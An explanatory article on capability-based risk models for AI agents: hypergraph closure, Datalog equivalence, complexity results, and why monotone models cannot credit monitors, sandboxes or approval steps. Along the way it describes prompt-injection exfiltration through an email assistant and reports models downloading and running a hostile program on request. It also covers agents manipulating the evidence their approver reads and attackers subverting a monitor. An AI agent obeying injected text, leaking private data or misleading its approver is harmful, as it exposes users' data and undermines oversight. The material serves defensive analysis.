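# Representing monitors, sandboxes and approval steps in capability-based risk models of AI agents

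## How does a capability-based risk model decide whether an agent is safe?

An AI agent is a generative AI model, usually a large language model, together with software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing files, running programs and sending messages. NIST, the US standards agency, defines agents as at least one model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asks how companies secure such systems. A tool is a function the model can call. A capability is something the agent can do with its tools, such as reading private files or sending messages outside the organisation. A single tool can provide several capabilities. For example, a mail tool lets an agent both read messages from strangers and send replies.

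A control is a safeguard added to an agent. A monitor watches the agent's actions and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks dangerous. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can access. An approval step makes the agent wait until a person or another program agrees to an action.

Commercial coding agents combine several of these. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. An automatic reviewer can handle some of those approvals, and OpenAI designed it to block, among other things, attempts to send private data to untrusted destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code with separate boundaries for the file system and the network. Anthropic also distinguishes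 supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. This distinction is useful for building a risk model because a sandbox without a network connection removes an ability, whereas an approval step leaves the ability in place and puts a condition on its use.

Abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models tend to follow instructions in whatever text they process and cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's. So an attacker can email somebody's assistant and ask it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. The attack needs all three abilities, and Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent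 all three.

A capability-based risk model has a list of what the agent can do, a set of rules about which abilities together enable others, and a procedure that computes whether the agent could do anything forbidden.

### The capability hypergraph

The capability hypergraph, from March 2026, is a very simple version. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) defines it as a finite set V of elements and a finite set of rules. Each rule is a pair (S, T), where S is the set of joint preconditions and T is the set of results. The rule fires when every element of S is present, and adds every element of T. The model is called a hypergraph because each rule is a "hyperedge", which leads from a set to a set rather than from one point to another like an arrow in an ordinary graph.

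The closure of a configuration A (a starting set of elements), written cl(A), consists of A and everything added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Some elements form the forbidden set F. A configuration A is safe if cl(A) contains no element of F, and the safe region is the set of all safe configurations.

Removing elements from a safe configuration cannot make it unsafe, because no additional rules can fire. The minimal unsafe sets therefore compactly describe the boundary of the safe region. A minimal unsafe set reaches a forbidden outcome, but none of its proper subsets does. A configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of these sets.

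A small example based on Willison's three ingredients will serve for everything that follows. The agent may have four capabilities: `read_private` (it can read private data), `read_untrusted` (text from strangers reaches it), `send` (it can send messages out) and `run_code` (it can run programs). There are four rules:

```
1.  read_private, read_untrusted, send      →  leak_by_message
2.  read_private, read_untrusted, run_code  →  leak_by_code
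3.  leak_by_message                         →  leak
4.  leak_by_code                            →  leak
```

The forbidden outcome is `leak`. Rule 2 is needed because a program with a network connection can send data out, just as an email can. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way for data to get out. The operator also has two controls. The `approval` control requires a person's consent for outgoing messages, and `sandbox` cuts running code off from the network. Neither appears in a rule yet.

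The four capabilities allow 16 combinations, of which three are unsafe: the preconditions of rule 1, the preconditions of rule 2, and all four capabilities together. The two sets of three are the minimal ones. (Strictly speaking `leak`, `leak_by_message` and `leak_by_code` are each a minimal unsafe set too, since V contains outcomes as well as capabilities, but nobody hands an agent a leak to start with.)

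### Computing the closure

The obvious program goes through all the rules, fires those it can, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing. This works but checks the same preconditions repeatedly. Spera's algorithm avoids the repetition by giving each rule a counter.

1. For every element, list the rules that have it as a precondition.
2. Set each rule's counter to its number of preconditions.
3. Mark the starting capabilities as reached and put them on a to-do list.
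4. Take one element off the to-do list and lower the counter of every rule that has it as a precondition. If a counter hits zero, all of that rule's preconditions are present: mark its results as reached, and put any new ones on the to-do list.
5. Repeat step 4 until the to-do list is empty. The reached elements are the closure.

For an agent with all four capabilities, the run goes as follows. The numbers are the counters after each step.

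| Element taken | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | the four capabilities |
| `read_private` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| `read_untrusted` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| `send` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | `leak_by_message` |
| `run_code` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | `leak_by_code` |
| `leak_by_message` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | `leak` |
| `leak_by_code` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (`leak` is already there) |
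| `leak` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The closure has seven elements, including `leak`, so the configuration is unsafe. If the operator removes `run_code`, the counter of rule 2 stops at 1, but the leak still happens by message. If the operator also removes `send`, both counters stop at 1, the closure contains only `read_private` and `read_untrusted`, and the configuration is safe.

The analysis also records which rules fired. Rule 1 followed by rule 3 leads to the leak, and so does rule 2 followed by rule 4. An auditor who doubts the verdict can check either route by hand without trusting the program.

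Let n be the number of elements, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in any one rule. Each element goes onto the to-do list at most once, so handling the list takes at most n steps. Each rule's counter goes down at most k times, so updating the counters takes at most mk steps. The total running time is therefore O(n + mk), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to n + mk. This assumes that each rule has a single result; a rule with several results can be split into several rules. In the example, n = 7, m = 4 and k = 3, so the bound is 19 steps. The run took 15 steps, removing seven elements from the list and lowering counters eight times.

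Re-reading every rule in every pass can take on the order of n × m × k steps. With 10,000 elements, 50,000 rules and three preconditions per rule, that is up to 1.5 billion steps, compared with 160,000 using counters. Counters make the check fast enough that an operator could rerun it whenever somebody installs a tool.

### Two safe agents can be unsafe together

The main reason for the framework is that the union of two safe configurations need not be safe, which Spera calls the non-compositionality of safety. Three elements, u₁, u₂ and f, are enough to show this. If f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f, then an agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because it reaches nothing new. A system with both reaches f and is therefore unsafe.

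Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, we could trace any dangerous element of the combined closure back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. At least one of the agents already had that capability, so that agent would have been unsafe by itself.

The proof is short, and the result is unsurprising to anyone who has written a rule with an "and" in it. The general idea is also older than the theorem. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to McCullough's work in computer security, which showed that non-interference (roughly, the guarantee that secret inputs do not affect public outputs) can fail when someone connects two systems that each have it. Still, the theorem shows that the common practice of certifying agents or plug-ins one at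 a time is not enough, because each can pass while the combination is unsafe. In the running example, a research assistant with `read_private` and `read_untrusted` passes, and so does a mailer with `send`, but together they can leak private data.

That verdict depends on the choice to take the union of the two agents' capabilities, which assumes that each agent can use whatever the other holds. If the assistant cannot pass anything to the mailer, the union overstates the danger. Wang and colleagues make the same choice for add-ons that run inside one agent, and describe it as a worst-case abstraction.

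The three elements also show that a capability can enlarge the closure more when another capability is already present. Adding u₂ to an empty configuration enlarges the closure by one element, but adding it where u₁ is present enlarges it by two. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), a companion paper on customer-service agents, relies on the opposite property, diminishing returns, for a guarantee about adding capabilities one at a time in order of immediate gain. That guarantee does not hold for rules with joint preconditions, but the closure and its algorithm do not depend on it.

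### The same model written as if-then rules

Logicians and database researchers have studied rules of this shape for decades. Datalog is a language for querying databases by means of if-then rules, and its propositional form has no variables, only plain statements that either follow from the given facts or do not. The translation is immediate. Each capability becomes a statement, each hyperedge becomes a rule, and one extra rule marks the forbidden outcome:

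```
has(read_private) and has(read_untrusted) and has(send)  ⇒  has(leak_by_message)
has(leak)  ⇒  forbidden
```

Spera proves that this translation loses nothing. The closure of a configuration is exactly the set of capabilities and outcomes that the Datalog program derives from it. The configuration is safe exactly when the program does not derive `forbidden`, and the minimal unsafe sets are exactly the smallest sets of facts from which `forbidden` follows. The reverse translation turns any propositional Datalog program into a capability hypergraph with the same conclusions. The proof relies mainly on the fact that both formalisms keep adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, until nothing changes. Van Emden and Kowalski showed in 1976 that this process ends in the smallest set of statements consistent with the facts and the rules.

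Spera acknowledges that the similarity between hyperedges and if-then rules is long known, and presents the exact two-way match as the contribution. The practical benefit is that existing database methods can be reused. Some update conclusions after a small change, so an operator who adds or deletes one rule need not recompute everything. Others track provenance, meaning which starting facts a conclusion rests on. In the running example, the provenance of `leak` is the two minimal unsafe sets, which an operator would want to know when deciding what to remove.

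The match also brings over a restriction from this fragment, whose rules can require that something be present but cannot require that something be absent. Even the verdict "safe if `forbidden` does not follow" contains a "not", which Spera has to evaluate in a separate layer after computing the closure.

### What counts as expensive

Several richer kinds of model cost more to evaluate than this one, and complexity theory has standard names for how much more. Four classes of yes-or-no question matter for comparing them:

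- **P**: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer.
- **coNP**: every "no" has such a proof.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

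P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Researchers usually assume that these classes differ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The counter algorithm checks safety in a capability hypergraph in polynomial time, so the problem is in P. Spera notes that it is also P-complete when the rules and the starting set are both part of the input, which suggests that spreading the work over many processors will not speed it up much in the worst case. This hardly matters, because the check takes little computation.

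Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but this cannot be right unless P = NP. We can test a set by computing its closure to check that it reaches a forbidden outcome, then recomputing the closure with each element removed in turn to check that it no longer does. Removing one element at a time is enough because smaller subsets cannot reach anything more. The test takes one more run than the set has elements, or four runs for the preconditions of rule 1, so the problem is in P.

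Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation. Suppose a forbidden outcome takes 20 steps, and either of two capabilities is enough for each step. Then 40 capabilities and 41 rules produce 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, a little over a million. Spera proposes computing the list once, offline, and checking each new group of agents against it. This is convenient when the list is short, and people can also use the list to see which combinations to avoid, but when it is long, it is better to compute the closure afresh for each group.

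### How often combinations matter in practice

Spera reports that real agents often depend on several things at once, which makes rules with joint preconditions useful in practice. Of 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% for the 500 runs from ToolBench G3, where agents call a wide range of web services, and 36.5% for the 400 runs from TaskBench, whose tasks come with explicit graphs of which tool needs which. In a further test, a planner that treats dependencies as a simple workflow acted before all the preconditions were in place in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. The hypergraph planner never did, but that follows from its definition rather than from the experiment.

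The labels are the weak point of this evidence. Spera's pipeline processed both benchmarks, and for ToolBench it also inferred the dependencies. It counted a dependency as joint when a capability followed from several others together but not from any chain of single steps. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the runs by hand. Their agreement on the ToolBench sample was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that does not measure how often the pipeline was right. Replications on two other benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, were pending. Confusingly, the Datalog paper attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities.

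Even if the number is accurate, it includes all joint dependencies, even harmless ones, so it is not an estimate of how many agents are unsafe. It is a reason to prefer rules with several preconditions to simple arrows.

Wang and colleagues addressed that question more directly. They collected 1,520 skills (add-ons that give a coding assistant new abilities) from the public registry ClawHub and scanned each for eight capabilities, such as reading files or opening outgoing network connections. They treated ten combinations of capabilities as forbidden. By that standard, 651 skills were safe individually, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills matched a forbidden combination.

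That count is deliberately generous, because the scanner matches text patterns and errs on the side of flagging. A human reviewer audited 200 of the matches after two language models had marked each one. Based on this audit, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. Under a further assumption about how matches overlap, about 4% of all pairs are truly risky. The figure covers only one registry and one list of forbidden combinations, but scanning each skill separately would have missed all of these pairs.

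Wang and colleagues also tested whether models use the capabilities they can reach. On a subset of pairs that made it possible to download and run a hostile program, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download call in all 39 trials with a direct request, and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped at the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment that kept the request fixed, compliance was highest when no skills were installed, at 17 of 18 trials. A closure describes what an agent could do under the written rules, but not how likely a particular model is to do it. If a rule is missing, the closure is too small, and there is no warning.

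*Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a shield that acts on such combinations while the agent runs. It represents each dangerous combination as a weighted hyperedge and makes the lowest-cost repair to unsafe tool calls. The main example combines untrusted content, private data and an external destination. Across several security benchmarks, 1.18% of attacks succeeded with the shield, compared with 27.03% without a defence.

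Wang and colleagues left sandboxes and confirmation prompts out of their static check. They accept that such measures can reduce the risk in a given deployment, but treat this as a separate engineering question. The running example doesn't account for them either. If we add `approval` and `sandbox` to the agent's four capabilities and run the algorithm again, neither triggers a rule, because no rule has either of them as a precondition. The closure now has nine elements and still includes `leak`. Writing more rules of the same kind for the two controls would not remove `leak`, because such rules can only add to the closure.

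## Why can such a model never show a control making an agent safer?

Adding elements to an agent's starting set never removes anything the agent can reach. Suppose a set A′ includes every element of A, and consider the rules in the order they fire from A. The first rule's preconditions are all in A, so they are also in A′. Each later rule needs only elements of A and results of earlier rules, which are all available from A′ too. Every rule that fires from A therefore also fires from A′, so cl(A′) includes all of cl(A).

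This is why `leak` stayed in the closure when we added `approval` and `sandbox` to the running example. Rule 1 still fired on `read_private`, `read_untrusted` and `send`. Adding any other safeguard would also leave `leak` in the closure.

No set of if-then rules can make the three capabilities unsafe without `approval` but safe with it. If the three capabilities are unsafe on their own, some chain of rules leads from them to a forbidden outcome. Every rule in that chain still fires when `approval` is added, so the larger set is unsafe too. Helper elements such as `approved_send` don't change this, because they only add to what can be reached.

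Spera proves more generally that the model can express every monotone yes-or-no question about the starting set, and no others. A question is monotone if adding an element never changes the answer from yes to no. The proof uses the question of whether the number of elements present is even, but it compares one element with two, where the answer changes from no to yes, which a monotone question allows. Comparing the empty set with one element repairs the proof, because the answer then changes from yes to no.

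The question "Can this agent leak private data?" is no longer monotone once an approval step can prevent the leak. Spera acknowledges that the match with Datalog does not directly capture non-monotone settings, such as those with revocable capabilities. The separate layers that Spera evaluates after the closure use "not", but their results never feed back into the closure, so they cannot block a leak.

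### Removing something instead

The proof is about adding elements, so an operator can still represent a control by taking something away.

The simplest option is to remove a capability. *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) does this in a dialogue system that uses closures to decide when it can reuse earlier answers. The system normally assumes that capabilities last for the whole planning period. When an access token expires or somebody withdraws a permission, it deletes the lost capability from the starting set and computes the closure again. This works for capabilities that the agent had from the start. But if the remaining capabilities still lead to the lost one, the new closure will contain it again.

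Removing a capability from the model is a suitable way to represent a sandbox, but removing all of `run_code` would be inaccurate because the agent can still run programs inside the sandbox and might use them to delete files. It is more accurate to split `run_code` into two capabilities, running programs and connecting to the network from them, and to remove only the network connection.

An approval step does not remove an ability, so it has to be represented differently. The operator can replace `send` in rule 1 with `send_unapproved`, meaning that the agent can send messages without anyone's consent. An agent with an approval step starts without this element, so rule 1 does not fire. The operator can also delete rule 1 itself. Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which introduced capability hypergraphs, covers this case: deleting a rule can only shrink the closure, and one fresh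 run computes the result.

These edits can all give the right verdict, but a person has to decide beforehand that the control works, and the edited model doesn't record that decision. If the approval step is later turned off, someone has to remember to restore `send_unapproved` or rule 1.

### What goes wrong when controls count as elements

Suppose instead that `approval` and `sandbox` are ordinary elements and that each combination gets the verdict the operator wants. The approval step prevents every leak by message, and the sandbox prevents every leak by code. Four capabilities and two controls allow 64 combinations. The monotone model classifies 12 of them as unsafe, but only 7 are unsafe when the effects of the controls are included. The table shows some of the combinations that include both `read_private` and `read_untrusted`.

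| The agent also has | Monotone model | Controls count |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | unsafe | unsafe |
| `send`, `approval` | unsafe | safe |
| `run_code`, `sandbox` | unsafe | safe |
| `send`, `run_code`, `approval` | unsafe | unsafe |
| `send`, `run_code`, `approval`, `sandbox` | unsafe | safe |

These verdicts are more accurate, but several convenient properties of the monotone model no longer hold. In that model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so an operator can uninstall anything without a new check. Now, removing `approval` from the safe combination in the second row makes it unsafe, so operators have to repeat the check after removals as well as additions.

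A list of minimal unsafe sets is also no longer enough to determine whether a configuration is safe. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are `read_private` and `read_untrusted` with either `send` or `run_code`, whether or not the controls count. Neither set contains a control, because in this example removing a control never makes an unsafe agent safe. Two models, one with 12 unsafe combinations and the other with seven, therefore have the same list.

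The list still works as a one-sided test, because a combination that contains neither set is safe. For an exact test, the operator has to record which control must be absent for each set to leak. This is `approval` for the first set and `sandbox` for the second.

Pooling controls across agents is also risky, because it may credit an agent with safeguards it lacks. Suppose one agent has `read_private`, `read_untrusted`, `send` and `approval`, and another has only `send`. The pooled set contains `approval`, so the verdict is "safe", but the first agent may be able to pass private data to the second, which sends it without approval. Pooling capabilities alone is cautious because it may credit an agent with abilities it lacks.

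### The cost of checking minimality

In the monotone model, |B| + 1 closure computations are enough to check whether a set B is a minimal unsafe set, because only B itself and the sets formed by removing one element from it need testing. Spera mistakenly claims that the problem is coNP-complete, based on a proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

One of the proof's two parts shows that the problem belongs to coNP. Spera notes that every "no" has a short proof, which shows either that B is safe or that B remains unsafe after losing some single element. But B has only |B| elements, so an algorithm can try removing each one, which already solves the problem in polynomial time.

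Spera tries to show that the problem is hard by translating another problem into it, that of checking whether a set is a minimal transversal. A transversal of a family of sets is a set T that shares at least one element with each of them, and T is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a transversal. Checking this is also easy, although Spera describes it as coNP-complete. An algorithm can check that T shares an element with every set in the family, then check that each element of T is the only one T shares with some set in the family. Translating this problem into Spera's therefore does not show that Spera's is hard.

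In the earlier example with 10,000 elements and 50,000 rules, the 21 closures for a set of 20 capabilities take at most 3.4 million steps. Checking every subset would take over a million closures and up to 168 billion steps.

The shortcut works because, in a monotone model, smaller subsets cannot reach anything more. This can fail when controls count. For example, suppose an operator installs two automatic reviewers for outgoing messages, and somebody has configured each to skip any message that the other could handle. Either reviewer alone checks everything, but with both installed, neither checks anything. We can write this with default negation, where "not x" counts as true when x cannot be derived:

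```
reviewer_a, not reviewer_b                       →  checked
reviewer_b, not reviewer_a                       →  checked
read_private, read_untrusted, send, not checked  →  leak_by_message
```

An agent with the three capabilities and both reviewers is unsafe. Removing any one element makes it safe, because the leak needs all three capabilities and either reviewer checks the messages when the other is absent. These five elements are still not a minimal unsafe set, since an agent with the three capabilities and no reviewer also leaks. A test that computes only six closures, one for the full set and one for each set with a single element removed, would wrongly classify the set as minimal.

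No quick method can replace the shortcut in general unless P = NP, because checking minimality with negation is coNP-complete. This holds even if "not" applies only to starting elements, so that each closure is still quick to compute. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof. One closure is enough to confirm either that B is safe or that a particular smaller subset of B is unsafe.

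We can show that the problem is also hard by translating unsatisfiability into it. Unsatisfiability is a standard coNP-complete problem in which we must decide whether a logical formula is false however we set its variables. Here the formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", that must all hold.

1. Create an element for each variable x₁, …, xₙ. If the element is present, the variable is true, and if it is absent, the variable is false. Add one extra element, s.
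2. For each clause, create an element and add rules that produce it when any part of the clause is true. The clause "x₁ or not x₂" gives the rules "x₁ → c₁" and "not x₂ → c₁".
3. Add a rule that produces the forbidden outcome if all the clause elements are present and s is absent.
4. Add a rule that produces the forbidden outcome from x₁, …, xₙ and s together.
5. Ask whether B = {x₁, …, xₙ, s} is a minimal unsafe set.

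B is unsafe because of the rule in step 4. A smaller subset that includes s is missing at least one variable, so neither rule for the forbidden outcome applies. A subset without s corresponds to one way of setting the variables, and it is unsafe exactly when that setting makes the formula true. So B is a minimal unsafe set exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Removing one element at a time would test only one of the 2ⁿ settings, the one where every variable is true.

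Access-control research contains a similar result. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) studies Next Generation Access Control, a standard for deciding who can use which resources, and shows that determining whether somebody could gain a permission they should not have is coNP-complete. The hardness proof uses a graph of one-way connections in which certain pairs cannot both exist. Finding a path is easy in an ordinary graph but NP-complete with these exclusions.

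The reviewers and the variables cause difficulty because each can either help bring about a forbidden outcome or prevent one. If capabilities only help and controls only prevent, the quick check works again, provided that each closure is computed with the controls taken into account. A minimal unsafe set then contains only capabilities, since removing a control would leave the set unsafe, and the monotone argument holds for sets of capabilities. So an operator whose controls do not interfere with one another can keep using the quick check.

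### How current assessments treat controls

SkillReact, the framework Wang and colleagues used to scan coding-assistant skills, is monotone because it only checks the union of the skills' capabilities for forbidden combinations. Wang and colleagues also propose a checker that runs when a user installs a skill and returns "block", "warn" or "allow", depending on which forbidden combinations the new skill completes.

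Installing a safeguard as a skill cannot clear an existing match and may create a new one. One of the ten forbidden combinations, data exfiltration, consists of reading files and opening outgoing network connections. A monitor that reads the agent's files and sends alerts over the network has both capabilities, so the scan would flag the monitor.

In one of the diagnostic tests, Wang and colleagues turned off the part of the scanner that detects outgoing network connections, and the share of flagged pairs fell from 22.25% to less than 2%. In this model, that is equivalent to running every skill in a sandbox without outgoing network access, so the drop gives a rough idea of how much a sandbox could matter. It is only rough because turning off the detection also changes which skills pass individually and so form pairs. Such a sandbox would be a heavy restriction, since the scanner found outgoing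 network access in 70.5% of all skills.

The false alarms that the human audit found had causes other than missing controls. The scanner sometimes detected a capability only because the documentation mentioned it, even in a phrase such as "no API keys needed". About 9% of the text that triggered the scanner was near a negating word. In other cases both capabilities were real, but no plausible use of the two skills would cause the harm.

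The share of real risks also varied between the forbidden combinations, from 1 in 20 for reverse shells, which let an outsider control the computer remotely, to 9 in 20 for privilege escalation. The audit did not measure how many of the real risks a sandbox or confirmation prompt would prevent.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a static analysis for organisations with many agents. The analysis draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps only arrows where the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, giving extra weight to sensitive resources. Each agent then counts as having its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The analysis reports possible collusion in three situations:

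- an approver can influence an agent whose access it can approve;
- an agent can influence its own approver;
- one agent can influence another, and their combined reach includes areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

Parisel proves that enlarging the group of agents being examined never removes a collusion finding. Adding a new agent to the organisation doesn't remove one either, because the arrows between existing agents stay in place. So adding an agent that approves other agents' requests can create new findings but never remove existing ones.

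In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to approve a release. The analysis flags this as possible collusion because the first agent could manipulate the decision. The warning is reasonable, since an approver that relies on evidence from the agent requesting approval may be easy to fool. But deleting the approver would also clear the warning, even though nobody would then review the release. The analysis has no way to credit the approver for refusing bad requests.

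Adding something can help with one condition. Parisel also requires the organisation to authorise every arrow, and a policy owner can meet this requirement by adding a pair of agents to the list of permitted influences. The entry records a person's decision to accept the influence, but it does not clear a collusion finding.

Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework treats controls separately from capabilities. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe it as a way for organisations to find, assess and reduce the risks of their agents. Every risk in its register has three parts:

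- **a source**, which may be a component such as a tool, the design of the system or a capability;
- **a failure mode**, such as an outsider manipulating the agent;
- **a hazard**, such as a data breach.

For each risk, the framework recommends controls that reduce either its likelihood or the damage it could do. Organisations must adopt the most important controls unchanged, and should adopt or adapt a second group. A third group is for high-risk systems. The framework treats systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier and in need of stricter controls. Khoo and colleagues warn that significant risk is likely to remain even after an organisation has added several controls.

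ARC can therefore express that a particular control reduces a particular risk, which a closure cannot. It offers this as guidance for people, who have to judge how well the control works in their own system. ARC also defines one capability partly by the absence of a control. "Official communication" means that the agent can publish statements on the organisation's behalf without human oversight. An agent that always waits for a person's approval lacks this capability, just as it lacks `send_unapproved` in the running example.

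### The case for leaving controls out

Leaving out controls that only prevent things is cautious, because such controls never let an agent do anything new. If an agent is safe when we ignore these controls, it is also safe when we count them. In the running example, 12 combinations are unsafe in the monotone model, including all seven that are unsafe when we count the controls. Ignoring the controls therefore causes five false alarms and misses no leaks.

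Parisel defends the static analysis as deliberately cautious. It credits an agent with everything the agent can reach, even though a path between two agents does not mean that data or commands actually flow along it. Researchers who model attacks on computer networks have also long assumed that attackers never lose what they have gained.

A "safe" verdict reached without counting controls also remains valid when a control fails, for example because somebody misconfigures the sandbox or a tired reviewer approves every message without reading it. This is especially valuable when the forbidden outcome is irreversible, as a leak of private data usually is.

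The argument holds only if the model includes whatever the control itself can do. Suppose an agent has only `read_private` and `read_untrusted`, so it is safe. The operator then adds a monitor that forwards suspicious messages to an outside security company. An attacker who manipulates the monitor may be able to use it to leak private data, and a model that leaves out the monitor would miss this. To be cautious, the operator should count the monitor's capabilities and ignore only its protective effect.

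The main drawback of this caution is that operators cannot use the model to compare controls. An email assistant has to read its owner's mail, read messages from strangers and send replies, so the model always classifies it as "unsafe". The operator cannot tell from this result whether an approval step is worth the delay, or whether a sandbox would help more. Only removing a capability could improve the result, and that might make the assistant useless. The model also gives the operator no reason to keep an approval step, because removing it doesn't change the result.

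Worst-case models are therefore most useful for screening. Agents that pass need no further analysis of their controls, as long as the rules are complete. Parisel suggests using the static analysis to find arrangements of permissions that need a redesign, approval steps or supervision while the agents run. But if the operator adds an approval step, repeating the analysis will give the same warning.

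## How did models of network attacks deal with the same problem?

An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine weaknesses in a computer network to reach a goal, such as control of a particular machine. It consists of exploits, which are attack steps with preconditions and effects. For example, breaking into a web server may require a bug in the server software and a firewall that lets outside traffic through. The effect is that the attacker can run programs on the server, which may be a precondition of the next exploit.

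*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) gives an example in which an attacker breaks into a company's web server and uses its access to a file server to replace a shared program with a malicious copy. When somebody at a workstation runs the program, the attacker gains control of the workstation too. The attack depends on how all three machines are configured, so checking only the workstation would miss it.

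A network attack model is the same kind of model as a capability hypergraph, with exploits as the rules. About twenty years earlier, network researchers had to decide how to represent defences.

### Searching every state

In early attack graphs, such as the one in Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, each node stood for a whole state of the attack. Sheyner and colleagues generated such graphs with a model checker, a program that checks whether any state a system can reach violates a given property. A state assigns "true" or "false" to every variable in the model, such as whether the attacker controls a given machine, so n variables give 2ⁿ possible states.

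*A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (Ou, 2005) reports that Sheyner's tool took about five seconds on a network with three machines and four kinds of attack. With two more machines, four more kinds of attack, and some more vulnerabilities and firewall settings, it took two hours. The number of possible states rose from 2⁹¹ to 2²²⁹, although only 101 states were reachable in the small example and 6,190 in the large one. Ou and colleagues later tried the tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

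Much of this work is wasted on tracking the order of events. If an attacker can carry out 20 unrelated break-ins, the graph has a separate node for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of finished and unfinished break-ins.

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) avoided this problem by assuming that an attacker never has to give up a privilege. The order of unrelated steps then doesn't matter. A program can mark each condition as reached and never unmark it, as the closure algorithm does, so the 20 break-ins need only 20 marks. The graph has one node per condition or exploit, and its size is polynomial in the size of the network.

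Their algorithm takes at most on the order of |A|² × |E| steps, where |A| is the number of conditions and |E| the number of exploits. Ou and colleagues estimated this as N⁶ for N machines, because |A| and |E| can both grow with the number of pairs of machines. They called the estimate very conservative and found no measurements on large networks to compare it with.

Models that assume monotonicity cannot represent some defences. Ou mentions that breaking into one web server may trigger an intrusion detection system, which then blocks further attacks. In a monotone model, the attacker can continue even after triggering the alarm.

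### Computing attacks with Datalog

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, in *MulVAL*, presented a tool of the same name that finds attacks using Datalog. Its rules contain variables, so a single rule can cover every machine in the network. This is the rule for attacking a service from a distance, in plain words:

```
Program runs on Host as User and listens on Port,
Program has a bug that lets remote attackers take it over,
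the attacker can reach Port on Host
    →  the attacker can run code on Host as User
```

The facts come from vulnerability scanners, configuration files and published security advisories. A Datalog engine then computes everything the attacker can achieve.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen extended MulVAL to produce a logical attack graph, which has a node for every fact and a node for every successful use of a rule. They say it shows why an attack can happen, whereas a graph of states shows how it can happen.

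For N machines, the size of a logical attack graph is at most proportional to N². Under the rule with the most cases to check, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach another if the network lets the first machine connect to it. This rule applies to pairs of machines, so it has about N² cases, and the set of rules stays the same as the network grows.

Ou and colleagues used MulVAL to generate graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a Pentium 4 computer with 1 GB of memory. The largest cases used nearly all of the memory. In this worst case, the running time grew faster than N² but more slowly than N³, where N is the number of machines. They also ran Sheyner's tool on smaller networks, where its running time grew exponentially, while MulVAL finished too quickly for them to see a trend. The two tools ran on different computers, but that cannot explain the difference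 in growth.

A compact graph can still contain an exponential number of routes. An earlier version of MulVAL that listed routes one at a time ran into this problem on a real network of 20 machines.

MulVAL's facts list the connections that the network permits, so it represents a firewall by omitting the connections that the firewall blocks. Removing the network connection from `run_code` represents a sandbox in the same way.

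### Putting defences back

Some defences, such as privilege separation, leave the connection open. In privilege separation, a service passes outside input to a helper process with very few privileges, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the helper gains few privileges. Ou represents this defence by adding the condition "not privilegeSeparated" to the rule for remote attacks. If the administrator records as a fact that a program uses privilege separation, the rule no longer applies to that program. Ou notes that the running time stays polynomial with such negation if the rules are stratified, meaning that they can be evaluated layer by layer.

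Swarup, Jajodia and Pamula (2005) looked for a compromise between searching all states and assuming that attackers never lose anything. They represented each attack as a rule that changes the network's state. They gave efficient algorithms for sets of rules that do not interfere with one another, and optimisations for other sets. Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, objected that their graphs could still grow exponentially and that they had reported no experiments.

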